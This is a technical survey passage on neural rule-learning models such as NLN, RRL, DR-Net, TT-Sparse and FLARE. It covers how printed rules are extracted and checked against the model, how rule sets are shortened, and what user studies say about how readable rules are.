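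When there are several classes, a weighted rule may support more than one of them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested a version of FLARE in which each rule could support only one class. Its score fell by 5 to 28 points on the datasets with more than two classes and did not change on the two-class dataset. Writing the multi-class models' rules as "IF these conditions hold, THEN this class" therefore leaves out information that the predictions depend on.

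Wang and colleagues suggest reading the rules with large weights first, since those with small weights mostly make slight adjustments. The effect of ignoring small contributions depends on the task. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez kept only the ten largest contributions to each FLARE prediction, macro-F1 fell by 0.32 points on two-class datasets and by 2.44 points on datasets with more classes.

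## Reading the rules off and checking that they are what the model computes

A clerk or an auditor usually sees a printout of the rules, not the network's weights. To produce it, someone has to decide which inputs each neuron really uses and how much of the output layer to show. Either decision can make the printed rules differ from the model that makes the predictions.

### From weights to rules

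The simplest method is thresholding, which keeps an input if the size of its weight is above 0.5 and drops it otherwise. Perreault and colleagues give the example of an AND neuron with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". Thresholding turns these into 1, −1 and 0, so the printed rule is "ball AND NOT green".

The soft neuron computes something slightly different. With no allowance for missing information, it starts from 1 and multiplies by 0.20 if the object is not a ball, by 0.35 if it is green and by 0.85 if it is not heavy:

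| Object | Soft output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|
| Light red ball | 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 | 1 |
| Heavy green ball | 1 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0 |
| Heavy red box | 0.20 × 1 × 1 = 0.20 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the two versions agree on these objects and on the other five possible ones. The difference between them matters more when several neurons feed into one output. If three rules each give a heavy green ball a score of 0.35, the ball fails all three printed rules, but a soft OR of the scores is 1 − 0.65³ = 0.73, so the soft model accepts it.

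Thresholding also treats each weight separately, so it can drop several conditions that only together made an AND false. Perreault and colleagues avoid this with a greedy procedure that fixes one weight at a time, working backwards from the output layer and taking the largest weights in each layer first. It tries each weight at 0 and at 1, or at −1 if the weight is negative, and keeps whichever value gives the smaller error on the training data. Suppose an AND neuron has a weight of 0.45 on both "salary" and "employed", which have the same value in every row. Thresholding would drop both. The greedy procedure keeps "salary" because, for a rejected applicant with neither, setting its weight to 0 would raise the neuron's output from 0.30 to 0.55, while setting it to 1 lowers the output to 0. "Employed" then makes no difference, and a later pruning step can remove it.

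The greedy procedure scores about one F1 point higher than thresholding on average, but it is slow. On the census data, the network has about 47,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights, and each weight can require two passes through about 26,000 training rows, for a total of more than two billion row evaluations. Perreault and colleagues call this step a severe limitation.

The procedure compares the network's predictions with the labels in the data, not with its own soft predictions, so a changed prediction counts as an improvement if it is closer to the label. The hard network is therefore a new model that needs its own test score.

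In RNS, DR-Net, TT-Sparse and RRL, the printed rules match what the network computes because the forward pass is already discrete. For example, an AND neuron in RNS with connection weights of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, and a negative gate on the third input, is printed as "x1 AND NOT x3". The weights of 0.7 and 0.1 count equally, both in the printed rule and in the network.

### How a printout can mislead

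Even with hard weights, the printed rules can leave out something that the model uses.

| Source of mismatch | Where it can occur |
|---|---|
| The model still runs with soft weights, but the rules show rounded ones | A softly trained network before discretisation, such as NLN |
| Conditions can be partly true | NLN, FLARE |
| The printout omits output weights or starting scores | RRL, RNS, FLARE, TT-Sparse |
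| The printout omits some rules | NLN's kidney model, Lal and Mithal's shortened rule lists |
| The default class, the order of the rules or the way to break ties is missing | NeuRules, DR-Net with several classes |
| Simplification ignores inputs that the training data lacks | TT-Sparse |

The kidney model of Perreault and colleagues combines two of these problems. It has 11 rules, but they print only four, followed by "otherwise, no kidney disease". One of the four predicts disease if albumin is not zero, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume (the share of blood made up of red cells) is below 48.3. The model's boundaries are soft, although the printed limits look sharp. For a patient with albumin in the urine who is just inside both limits, each blood condition is only a little more than half true, so the rule is about 0.25 true. Whether the model predicts disease then depends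 on its other rules, most of which are not printed, and on its cut-off, which is not printed either.

The seven unprinted rules help with such patients. Perreault and colleagues explain that a network with soft boundaries keeps redundant rules because they push its output for sick patients closer to 1. For instance, if two rules are each 0.6 true, a plain OR of them gives 0.84. The four printed rules alone classify all 400 patients correctly. Three other sets of four rules do too, and they differ from the printed set only in the exact limits within one rule. Different sets would give different answers for a new patient whose values fall between those limits, although every set matches the model on all the available data.

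Readers can also get a prediction wrong by leaving out the starting score. Soegeng and colleagues print a TT-Sparse model for heart disease in which the score starts at −1.04 and chest pain during exercise adds 0.97. A patient who meets only this condition scores −0.07, which the model converts to a 48 per cent chance of disease. Without the starting score, a reader would calculate 73 per cent.

They also print an example from NeuRules with five rules for predicting diabetes and no default class. A patient with a value of 2 on feature 0, 1 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 4 matches none of the rules, so the printout gives no prediction. Other patients match two rules with opposite classes. For example, if feature 0 is 1 and the other features are 0, the first rule predicts class 1 and the fourth predicts class 0. The number beside the first rule is 3.19, and the number beside the fourth is 5.97.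 If these numbers are priorities, as seems likely, the fourth rule wins, and someone who reads from the top and stops at the first match gets the wrong answer.

Rounded numbers cause smaller errors of the same kind. If the learned limit for haemoglobin were 14.94, a printed limit of 14.9 would put a patient at exactly 14.9 on the wrong side.

### Which systems are exact by construction

For a two-class problem, DR-Net's printed rules are the whole model, because the output is a plain OR of hard rules. The printed rules of RNS and the hard version of RRL also match the model exactly if they include every weight and threshold at full precision. The formulas of Perreault and colleagues become ordinary logic when all inputs are true or false, all weights are −1, 0 or 1, and the network makes no allowance for missing information. These conditions can hold for a model of a tic-tac-toe board, but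 not for one with soft limits on blood values.

TT-Sparse is exact for a different reason. Soegeng and colleagues record each neuron's output for every combination of its inputs, so the resulting truth table describes exactly what the neuron computes, whatever its weights.

Shortening the table into a formula can lose this exactness. If a combination of inputs never occurs in the training data, the simplification algorithm can assign it whichever output gives the shorter formula. The printed formula then matches the neuron on every combination in the training data, but not necessarily on others.

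Suppose a TT-Sparse neuron computes the lending formula, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4, and the bank's training data contains no defaulters. The algorithm can then assign either output to the eight input combinations with a default (x3 = 1), and the shortest resulting formula is (x1 AND x4) OR (x2 AND x4). The neuron still rejects a defaulter who has a salary and proof of identity, but the printed rule accepts that person. The bank can avoid the mismatch by printing the longer formula or by running the short one as its model, though with the short one it would lend to defaulters.

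The same technique is harmless when the ignored combination is impossible. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues describe a forerunner of TT-Sparse in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*. Its neurons have up to nine inputs, which gives up to 512 input combinations. One of the rules requires that a person was born in the UK, did not go to university, is not married and was NOT born in the US. The researchers drop the last condition because nobody is born in both countries. The two versions of the rule could disagree only if there were a data-entry error. A later step in the method, which reduces the number of rules, can change predictions for real people.

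### A procedure for checking

A person with a printed rule set and access to the deployed model can check one against the other without knowing how the network works.

1. Write a small program from the printout alone, using the numbers exactly as printed.
2. If the columns have few possible values, compare the program with the model on every possible input.
3. Otherwise, compare them on held-out rows and on random rows that do not resemble the data.
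4. Flip single conditions and see whether the model's output changes in the same way as the program's.

Checking every input is possible more often than the number of binarised features suggests. Lal and Mithal's census data has nine columns, with 41 categories in total after the numerical columns are binned. Forty-one independent true-or-false features would allow about 2.2 trillion inputs, but each column takes only one value at a time, so there are only 108,864 possible rows. Their car data has 1,728. For a numerical column with hard thresholds, it is enough to test one value from each gap between neighbouring thresholds, using the thresholds of both the program and the model. Soft boundaries require testing several values close to each threshold, because the program and the model are likely to give different answers there.

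When there are too many possible inputs to list, random rows can reveal errors that do not show up on ordinary data. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) generates such rows by drawing each feature at random between its lowest and highest value in the original data. It uses them to build rules that imitate a neural network, but they can also be used to check printed rules against a model. If the rules and the model agree on all 3,000 random rows, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.1 per cent of rows drawn this way. Some of these rows will describe people who could not exist, so the auditor should look at each disagreement before counting it as a fault.

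Random rows rarely test long rules. If a rule has ten conditions and each is true for half the rows, independently of the others, the rule holds on about three of the 3,000 rows. Flipping one condition at a time avoids this problem because it starts from a row that satisfies the rule. Under the lending formula, the model should approve an applicant with a salary and proof of identity but no guarantor and no default. Removing the salary, removing the proof of identity or adding a default should each change the decision to a rejection, while adding a guarantor should change nothing. If the model has not fully learned NOT x3, adding a default is the flip most likely to reveal it.

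A few details make these tests more reliable:

- Change the value in the table, not a single binarised feature. Raising an age from 25 to 65 switches both "age > 30" and "age > 60", and switching only the latter would create an impossible person.
- In a points system, compare the scores as well as the classes. A rule can be missing from the printout without changing the predicted class on the rows tested. In RNS, where false counts as −1, turning off a rule with a weight of 0.7 should lower the score by 1.4.
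- Also change columns that no printed rule mentions. If the model's output moves, the printout is incomplete.

### Why agreement on test rows is weak evidence

Researchers who extract rules from ordinary networks usually measure fidelity on test data. Lal and Mithal did this for two explanations that, unlike their full rule list, are not exact. One is a shortened list without the rules that match no training row, and the other is a decision tree that they trained to imitate the network's answers. They also measured fidelity separately on the test rows that the network classified wrongly (all figures are percentages):

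| Dataset | Tree, all test rows | Tree, network's errors | Shortened list, all test rows | Shortened list, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 94.9 | 85.5 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Contraception | 93.6 | 90.4 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Nursery admission | 98.4 | 87.5 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Car ratings | 95.1 | 38.5 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

On the nursery data, the shortened list matches the network on almost all of the test set, but on barely half of the examples the network misclassifies. Shortening removed only 38 of the 280 rules, but those 38 describe how the network handles combinations that were absent from the training data, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

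The two lowest figures for the shortened list probably rest on few cases. If the test sets are a fifth of the data, the percentages are 17 of 32 errors for nursery admission and 7 of 13 for cars. Even so, they cast doubt on Lal and Mithal's conclusion that people can safely prune the lists, because a rejected applicant who suspects a mistake needs an explanation that is accurate in the cases the network gets wrong.

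A rule set can also have high fidelity because one class is rare. If a model predicts "fraud" for 5 of 100 transactions, a rule set that never predicts fraud has a fidelity of 95 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for this rule set.

Correlated columns can also make a wrong rule look right. If postcode and ethnicity coincide almost perfectly in a bank's data, a printed rule about postcode can match nearly every prediction of a model that actually uses ethnicity. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, where the outputs agree, from internal fidelity, where the decision process agrees too. One existing way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the columns by importance in the model and in the rules, then compare the rankings. A more direct test is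 to change a single condition. If the printed rule is right, changing the ethnicity while keeping the postcode should not affect the model's prediction.

Recent work on much larger models makes interventions part of the definition of a faithful explanation. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied three networks that predict labels for a new table without being retrained on it. The three have nearly the same average accuracy on 49 datasets, between 85.4 and 86.4 per cent. For each network, the researchers looked for a simple rule that describes how it reaches a prediction. To count as faithful, a rule had to meet four requirements:

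- its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's;
- its predicted classes agree with the network's at a kappa of 0.8 or more;
- it survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

For the network TabPFNv2, the best rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the ninth layer's attention to each. When Biloš and colleagues spread that layer's attention equally across the rows, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent, the same as always guessing the most common class. The layer is therefore necessary for the predictions, as it should be if the rule is right. The rule passed all four tests on 40 of the 49 datasets.

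In TabICLv2, another of the networks, three different ways of reading a prediction from the final layer come within about one percentage point of the network's own accuracy. The first picks the class with the nearest average, the second takes a vote among the five nearest rows, and the third uses a weighted sum. Comparing their accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer any of them as a description of what the network does.

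The numerical requirements are loose for rule networks, which aim for perfect agreement, but the fourth requirement applies well to them. An auditor can switch off every neuron that has no printed rule and see whether any predictions change. For the kidney model, the auditor would switch off the seven unprinted rules and test the remaining four on new patients, especially those with values close to the printed limits. The auditor can also switch off one printed rule at a time. In DR-Net, the rows that only that rule covers should change from "yes" to "no", and no other row should change.

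Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's layer by layer. Rule networks are unusually easy to test against this standard because each printed rule normally corresponds to one neuron. An auditor can compare each rule's truth value with its neuron's output on every test row, and so find errors that cancel out in the final prediction.

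This standard is sometimes stricter than necessary. If someone merges two rules into a shorter one with the same meaning, the steps no longer match the neurons, but every applicant still gets the same answer. When an auditor has compared the rules with the model on every possible input, matching the steps adds little. It is most useful when a table has too many columns to check every input, because the rules and the model may disagree on rows that nobody has tested.

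## Keeping the rule set short

A printed rule set can match the model exactly and still be too long to check. When Perreault and colleagues trained RRL on census data, the model produced an average of 2,855 rules with about four conditions each. At ten seconds per rule, reading them once would take nearly eight hours. Designers can shorten a rule set by setting limits before training, adding penalties during training, and pruning or logically minimising the rules afterwards.

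### Limits before training

A network cannot learn more rules than it has rule neurons. DR-Net has 50, Perreault and colleagues' NLN has 128, and TT-Sparse has at most 50 truth-table nodes. In Perreault and colleagues' comparison, RRL had 1,024 logical neurons on most datasets and 8,192 on the census data. Part of the difference in length between NLN's and RRL's rule sets therefore comes from the settings, which limited NLN to 128 rules.

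FLARE also caps the length of each rule at three conditions. In its standard version, 100 of the 120 rules in each model have only one. Longer rules can shrink during training, because every condition after the first has a learned switch that can turn it off. For readers who want a short model, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained a small version with at most 40 rules. It ends up with about 33 rules, averaging 1.4 conditions. This table shows average results on their 42 datasets, with two methods that take their rules from decision trees for comparison:

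| Model | Rules | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE, at most two conditions per rule | 18 | 72.04 |
| FIGS (sum of small trees) | 28.5 | 72.64 |
| FLARE, small version | 33 | 74.00 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules from many trees) | 378 | 74.40 |
| FLARE, full version | up to 960 | 77.67 |

The full version scores 3.67 points higher than the small one according to the paper's table (the text gives 3.24), but a reader may have to go through 29 times as many rules.

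The 960 rules come from averaging eight models, and many must be duplicates. Ten numerical columns with seven labels each allow only 170 different one-condition rules, including those with "at most" and "at least" conditions, but the eight models contain 800 in total. Because the models share the same ranges, someone printing the rules can merge duplicates by adding their points, without changing any prediction.

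TT-Sparse limits the number of inputs to each node, but a node's formula can still be long. A node with six inputs can compute "at least three of these six conditions hold" with a simple weighted sum. Writing this in DNF takes 20 rules with three literals each. Most learned nodes are simpler, and nodes with six inputs average 19 literals.

The limit works best when it applies throughout training. Soegeng and colleagues compared it with three ways of thinning out a node that starts with all its connections. On heart-disease data, the results were:

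| Method | AUC | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of inputs from the start | 0.931 | 11 |
| Trained on-off gates | 0.893 | 55 |
| Penalty on weights, then pruning | 0.902 | 155 |
| Penalty on weights, then keep the largest | 0.904 | 321 |

The TT-Sparse paper explains that a fully connected node spreads information over many inputs, so removing most of them later destroys what the node has learned. The paper also says that TT-Sparse has the best trade-off between accuracy and size on all four datasets tested. TT-Sparse does have the best score on all four, but on the yeast data the version with a penalty and pruning is shorter, with 96 literals against 110.

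### Penalties during training

A penalty raises the training error as the model gets more complex. The simplest kind, called L1, adds up the sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by a small factor, which is 0.001 in NLN. L1 suits a neuron in which a small weight has a small effect.

L1 does not suit DR-Net, where even a tiny weight has its full effect. Qiao and colleagues therefore penalise the on-off masks instead of the weights:

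penalty = (1/m) × sum over the rules of r(1 + c₁ + c₂ + ...)

Here m is the number of rule neurons, r is the probability that the mask keeps the rule, and each c is the probability that it keeps one of the rule's conditions. Before the division by m, a rule with three conditions adds 4 to the sum if all these probabilities are 1. If r is 0, the rule adds nothing, however many conditions it has.

This penalty reduces the total size of the rule set but does not necessarily keep individual rules short. The penalty is 12 for three rules with three conditions each, and also for a single rule with eleven conditions. On the census data, DR-Net learned about 6 rules averaging 13.5 conditions each.

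Penalties can also shorten a rule too much. If L1 removes every condition from an AND, the AND is always true, and a rule set that includes it predicts "yes" for everyone. To prevent this, Perreault and colleagues add a second penalty for any neuron whose weights have a total size s below 1:

0.1 × (1 − s)²

If s, the sum of the neuron's weights, is 0.4, this penalty pushes each weight up with a slope of 0.12, while L1 pulls it down with a slope of 0.001. If the data have no influence on the neuron, the two balance when s is 0.995. The penalty does not guarantee a usable rule, because ten weights of 0.1 also add up to 1 and none of them is a clear condition.

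### Pruning after training

Once the weights are fixed at −1, 0 or 1, Perreault and colleagues try removing each remaining weight, starting from the output layer. They keep the removal if the training error falls or stays the same, and repeat the process until nothing more changes.

This pruning method is cautious because it never allows a slightly higher error, even to make a rule much shorter. That may be one reason NLN still has 69 rules averaging 22.5 conditions on the census data.

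A further step removes rules that another rule makes unnecessary. Suppose "diabetes" predicts kidney disease correctly for 90 per cent of the patients it covers, and "diabetes AND over 60" does so for 70 per cent. The method deletes the second rule, because the first covers every patient the second does and is more reliable. If the narrower rule were more reliable, the method would keep it, because a doctor would learn something extra from it.

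Soft boundaries often cause this check to miss narrower rules that a broader rule covers. If the narrower rule is true to degree 0.91 for even one patient and the broader rule only to degree 0.90, the method no longer treats the narrower rule as covered.

Two rules can also make a third unnecessary when neither does so alone. Perreault and colleagues trained NLN to predict which genes in a cell would be active at the next time step. The true rules for one gene in the mammalian cell cycle include:

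- NOT A5 AND A6
- NOT A5 AND NOT A10
- A6 AND A10

The first rule is redundant. Whenever it holds, so does the third rule if A10 is on or the second if A10 is off. Comparing rules in pairs would not reveal this. NLN nevertheless learned only the second and third rules, so its rule set was shorter than the original and computed the same function. On data about budding yeast, however, it replaced two true rules with one broader, incorrect rule.

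Pruning can also shorten a merged model. The five NLNs behind the merged kidney model had 34 rules in total, and pruning cut them to 11. The best pairs of rules still reach an F1 score of 98.99. But the researchers pruned the model and picked these pairs on the same 400 patients, so the score is weak evidence of how well two rules would work on new patients.

TT-Sparse removes the network's smallest weights in rounds and retrains the rest. This pruning changes the network, but it happens before rule extraction, so the extracted rules describe the pruned network.

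### Minimising the logic

Some rules can be shortened without changing any answer. Take "A AND B" OR "A AND NOT B". Both rules require A, so they can be rewritten as

A AND (B OR NOT B).

The bracket is always true, which leaves just A. Two rules with four literals have become one rule with one literal.

The Quine-McCluskey method does this systematically for a whole truth table:

1. List every input for which the formula is true, as a string of 0s and 1s.
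2. Merge any two strings that differ in exactly one place, and put a dash there. Repeat until no more strings merge.
3. From the strings that cannot merge further, choose the smallest set that covers all the true inputs.

In the example, A and B give the strings 11 and 10. They merge into 1–, which means "A is true and B doesn't matter".

The lending formula, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4, is true for the inputs 0101, 1001 and 1101. Written as three separate rules, these would need 12 literals. The first and third merge into –101, and the second and third merge into 1–01. These are the two DNF rules "x2 AND NOT x3 AND x4" and "x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4", which have six literals in total.

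Learned models can contain two rules that a single shorter rule could replace. For one gene in the thale cress *Arabidopsis*, NLN learned "A7 AND A10" and "A7 AND NOT A10" where the true rule is "A7". Pruning should have removed A10, since dropping it from either rule doesn't change the prediction for that gene. But the network predicts 15 genes at once, and A10 may have been kept because each rule was also used for another gene that needed the condition.

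Quine-McCluskey is only practical for small truth tables, since six inputs give 64 rows and thirty give more than a billion. Soegeng and colleagues therefore minimise each node separately, so the method cannot detect when the logic of two nodes overlaps.

Ignoring input combinations that never occur in the training data shortens the formulas further, at the cost of exactness. These are the average numbers of literals per node:

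| Inputs per node | Exact minimisation | Ignoring unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 19.24 | 7.13 |

With six inputs, ignoring unseen input combinations removes 63 per cent of the literals that remain after exact minimisation. Soegeng and colleagues report the size of TT-Sparse using these shorter formulas. The original network's test score applies to the shorter formulas only if the network and the formulas give the same answers on the test rows.

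### When to test the model again

Whether a shortened rule set needs a new test depends on how someone shortened it.

| Step | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Exact Quine-McCluskey minimisation | None, on any input |
| Merging duplicate FLARE rules by adding their points | None, on any input |
| Minimisation that ignores unseen combinations | None on training rows, but possible changes elsewhere |
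| Removing weights that do not raise the training error | Possible changes on any row |
| Deleting a rule that a more reliable one covers | Possible changes on any row |
| Removing small weights and retraining | A new model |

Deleting a covered rule can change NLN's probabilities even on the training data. In the diabetes example, the predicted chance of disease for a patient over 60 who meets both rules is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, ignoring the background chance. Deleting the covered rule lowers it to 0.90, which would change the prediction if the cut-off were 0.95.

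If a shortening step can change predictions, the shortened model needs its own test score. For NLN, that score must come from rows not used at any stage of building the model, because Perreault and colleagues also use the validation rows for pruning.

### Size and accuracy together

A short rule set is only useful if it still predicts well. Perreault and colleagues report these average numbers of rules and conditions per rule, with the F1 score in brackets:

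| Dataset | NLN | RRL | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 8.0 × 3.0 (100) | 313.6 × 2.0 (100) | 29.8 × 4.9 (83.9) |
| Chess endgame | 9.2 × 5.6 (99.3) | 461.8 × 1.6 (99.5) | 18.8 × 4.6 (97.9) |
| Kidney disease | 6.8 × 2.5 (98.1) | 35.0 × 1.1 (98.9) | 3.0 × 1.7 (97.7) |
| Wine | 29.4 × 5.5 (94.4) | 38.6 × 1.1 (95.6) | 4.2 × 2.3 (95.9) |
| Census income | 69.2 × 22.5 (65.4) | 2,855.2 × 4.0 (80.3) | 5.6 × 2.6 (60.5) |

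On tic-tac-toe, NLN learns eight rules, which are the eight ways to win. On average, RRL learns 313.6 rules, which include only six of the eight.

On the wine data, NLN has fewer rules than RRL, but they are longer, so NLN has about 163 conditions in total and RRL about 42. RRL is also slightly more accurate. The decision diagram has only about 10 conditions and the best score of the three. On the census data, NLN has about 1,560 conditions and RRL about 11,500, but most people would still consider both models long.

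RRL doesn't have to be that long. Soegeng and colleagues also trained it on census income data, and their version has only 307 literals. They tried several settings for each method and reported the best compromise between size and accuracy. Here are four of their datasets, with the number of literals first and the AUC in brackets:

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | RRL | NeuRules | GLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
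| Reoffending | 9 (0.730) | 17 (0.683) | 280 (0.713) | 38 (0.724) |
| Heart disease | 11 (0.931) | 29 (0.866) | 100 (0.866) | 39 (0.915) |
| Eye movements | 76 (0.631) | 64 (0.593) | 715 (0.598) | 16 (0.628) |
| Census income | 152 (0.915) | 307 (0.896) | 413 (0.880) | 28 (0.896) |

TT-Sparse has the highest AUC on all four datasets and the shortest rule sets on the first two. GLRM, which uses no neural network, has the shortest rule sets on the other two. On the eye-movement data, TT-Sparse uses almost five times as many literals as GLRM, and its AUC is 0.003 higher.

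### Comparison with integer programming

GLRM finds its rules by column generation, which adds a candidate rule only if it would improve the current solution. Dash and colleagues use the same technique to solve their integer program. Qiao and colleagues compared DR-Net with a slightly modified version of that program, measuring size as the number of rules plus the number of conditions:

| Dataset | DR-Net accuracy | DR-Net size | Integer program accuracy | Integer program size |
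|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 84.42 | 109.4 | 83.68 | 112.8 |
| Census income | 82.97 | 86.0 | 82.67 | 120.0 |
| Home-loan credit | 69.71 | 13.8 | 68.65 | 3.4 |

DR-Net is more accurate by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but the standard errors range from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so these leads are weak evidence. On a fourth dataset, about house prices, DR-Net is again more accurate, but its size is 85.0, compared with 28.6.

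On the census data, DR-Net produces about 6 rules averaging 13.5 conditions each, while the integer program produces about 25 rules averaging 3.8. A clerk explaining one approval would probably prefer a short rule, but an auditor who has to read the whole set might prefer DR-Net's because it has fewer conditions in total.

Perreault and colleagues made a similar comparison on records of computer-network connections, where the task is to detect attacks. They compared NLN with Logical Analysis of Data, which uses integer programming to find a DNF rule set. NLN produced 24 rules and had an F1 score of 99.73 on the training data, while Logical Analysis of Data produced 37 rules and scored 95.94. On the test data, which include 16 types of attack absent from the training data, NLN scored 81.37 and Logical Analysis of Data scored 84.78. Perreault and colleagues suggest that the extra rules help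 to cover unseen attacks.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The number of rules in a model depends on what counts as a rule. Soegeng and colleagues' printed model for heart disease has five weighted parts. Three are single conditions, one is an OR of three conjunctions, and one is an OR of two. The same model has:

- 5 rules, if each weighted part counts as one;
- 8 rules, if a rule is a conjunction;
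- 14 literals;
- a complexity of 15 by Soegeng and colleagues' own measure, which also counts the starting score;
- a size of 22 by Qiao and colleagues' measure, which adds the 8 conjunctions to the 14 literals.

Groups of categories cause larger differences. Perreault and colleagues count each category in a group towards the rule's size, so a rule that requires one of four jobs and one of four regions counts as one rule of size 8. With plain conjunctions, the same logic takes 4 × 4 = 16 rules and 32 literals. They acknowledge that comparing 24 rules with 37 on the network data is unfair, because an NLN rule can express more.

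Their counting method can also make NLN's rules seem longer than they are to read. Among twelve jobs, "anyone but a technician" counts as 11, whereas DR-Net needs only one negated literal. This may explain part of the 22.5 conditions per rule on the census data. Intervals have the same problem, since "below 0.1 or between 10 and 15" can be counted as one condition or three thresholds.

Most complexity counts also ignore the weights. One of Soegeng and colleagues' models, which identifies three species of iris, has a complexity of 7. A reader needs ten weights and three starting scores to use it, but the weights add nothing to the count and the starting scores together add only one point. A DR-Net rule set of the same size has no weights and takes much less arithmetic to apply.

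A fair comparison would expand every group and interval into the same basic literals, count the weights separately, and report the test score of the exact rule set that was counted.

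## Whether people can read the rules

Counting rules and literals is only a substitute for testing whether people can read a rule set, and sometimes a poor one. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) borrows an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver reaches the destination by taking every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. These directions are short and exact, but almost no driver could follow them.

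### What an experiment can measure

Suppose a clerk has the lending policy, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4, printed on a card. An experimenter can measure several things:

- Prediction: the clerk reads an applicant's form and says what the model will decide.
- "What if" questions: the clerk says whether the decision would change if the default disappeared from the record.
- Error detection: the experimenter puts a mistake on the card and sees whether the clerk objects.
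- Time: how long each answer takes.
- Plausibility: the clerk rates how convincing the policy is.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. If the card leaves out the condition on defaults, the clerk has less to check and will probably predict the model's decisions faster. But the clerk may never notice that the bank now lends to defaulters.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three of these qualities. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. For example, the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but conflicts with what people know about the weather.

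Prediction scores should also be compared with a baseline, because a clerk who rejects everyone is right on 13 of the 16 possible applicants, or 81 per cent, without reading the card. A fair test would include as many approvals as rejections, and some applicants who fail only one condition.

### Size and order

People generally do worse with larger models. In a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, as summarised by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. The link was weaker in parts of the study, and the participants may have known little about the subject. A 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues found a clear link between the size of a decision tree and how well people understood it.

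Features other than length can also slow readers. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes experiments by Lage and colleagues in which both the size of rules and repeated terms could affect speed, accuracy and confidence. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, mention that people in the same research took longer when the rules defined a new term and reused it than when the rules repeated the full description, even though repetition meant more lines to read.

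This result suggests that literal counts can be a misleading measure of readability. Suppose a bank has ten rules that each contain "salary OR guarantor". If it defines "supported" to mean this condition and uses the new word in all ten rules, the count falls from 20 literals to 12, including the two in the definition, but the rules may take longer to read.

Whether the rules are ordered also matters. For *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students who had passed a screening question on rules studied models from five rule learners and used them to predict two cases. They were least accurate with the only ordered model, a rule list joined by "else if". They were fastest with the paper's own method, which lets one condition include several values of a column, and took less than half as long with it as with two of the older methods.

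The paper suggests that the order made the list harder to understand. The models also differed in size and content, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of order. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* reports a similar result from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), whose readers interpreted rule sets more accurately and quickly than rule lists. In both comparisons, the researchers tested their own kind of rule set against someone else's list. The evidence still gives some reason to expect the lists from NeuRules and RL-Net to be harder to read than unordered sets of the same size.

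People can work with a fairly long list of rules if they have a good display. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people aged 22 to 30 used an interactive grid to study 20 rules extracted from a neural network that predicts diabetes. They completed 12 tasks in an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds, and most of their answers were correct. A task that required comparing several rules and features took longer. The study had no second group that read the rules as plain text, so we can't tell how much the grid helped.

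The list in that study had 20 rules with at most three conditions each, so at most 60 conditions in total. NLN's rules for the census data have about 1,560 conditions, so good results with the shorter list are weak evidence of whether people can read a model that size.

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists other features that can make rules harder to understand, including the number of columns they use and how much they overlap. It adds that no complete study of these effects exists.

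### When longer rules are more convincing

People who find short rules easier to apply may still find long ones more believable. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered roughly the same number of cases. The workers rated which rule in each pair was more plausible on a five-point scale. The researchers picked topics that people could judge by common sense but not check from memory.

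In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

The table shows the correlation between rule length and plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means that people found longer rules more plausible. The last column comes from a second experiment, which also tested whether the workers understood "and".

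| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation with the test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Workers preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference on the other two.

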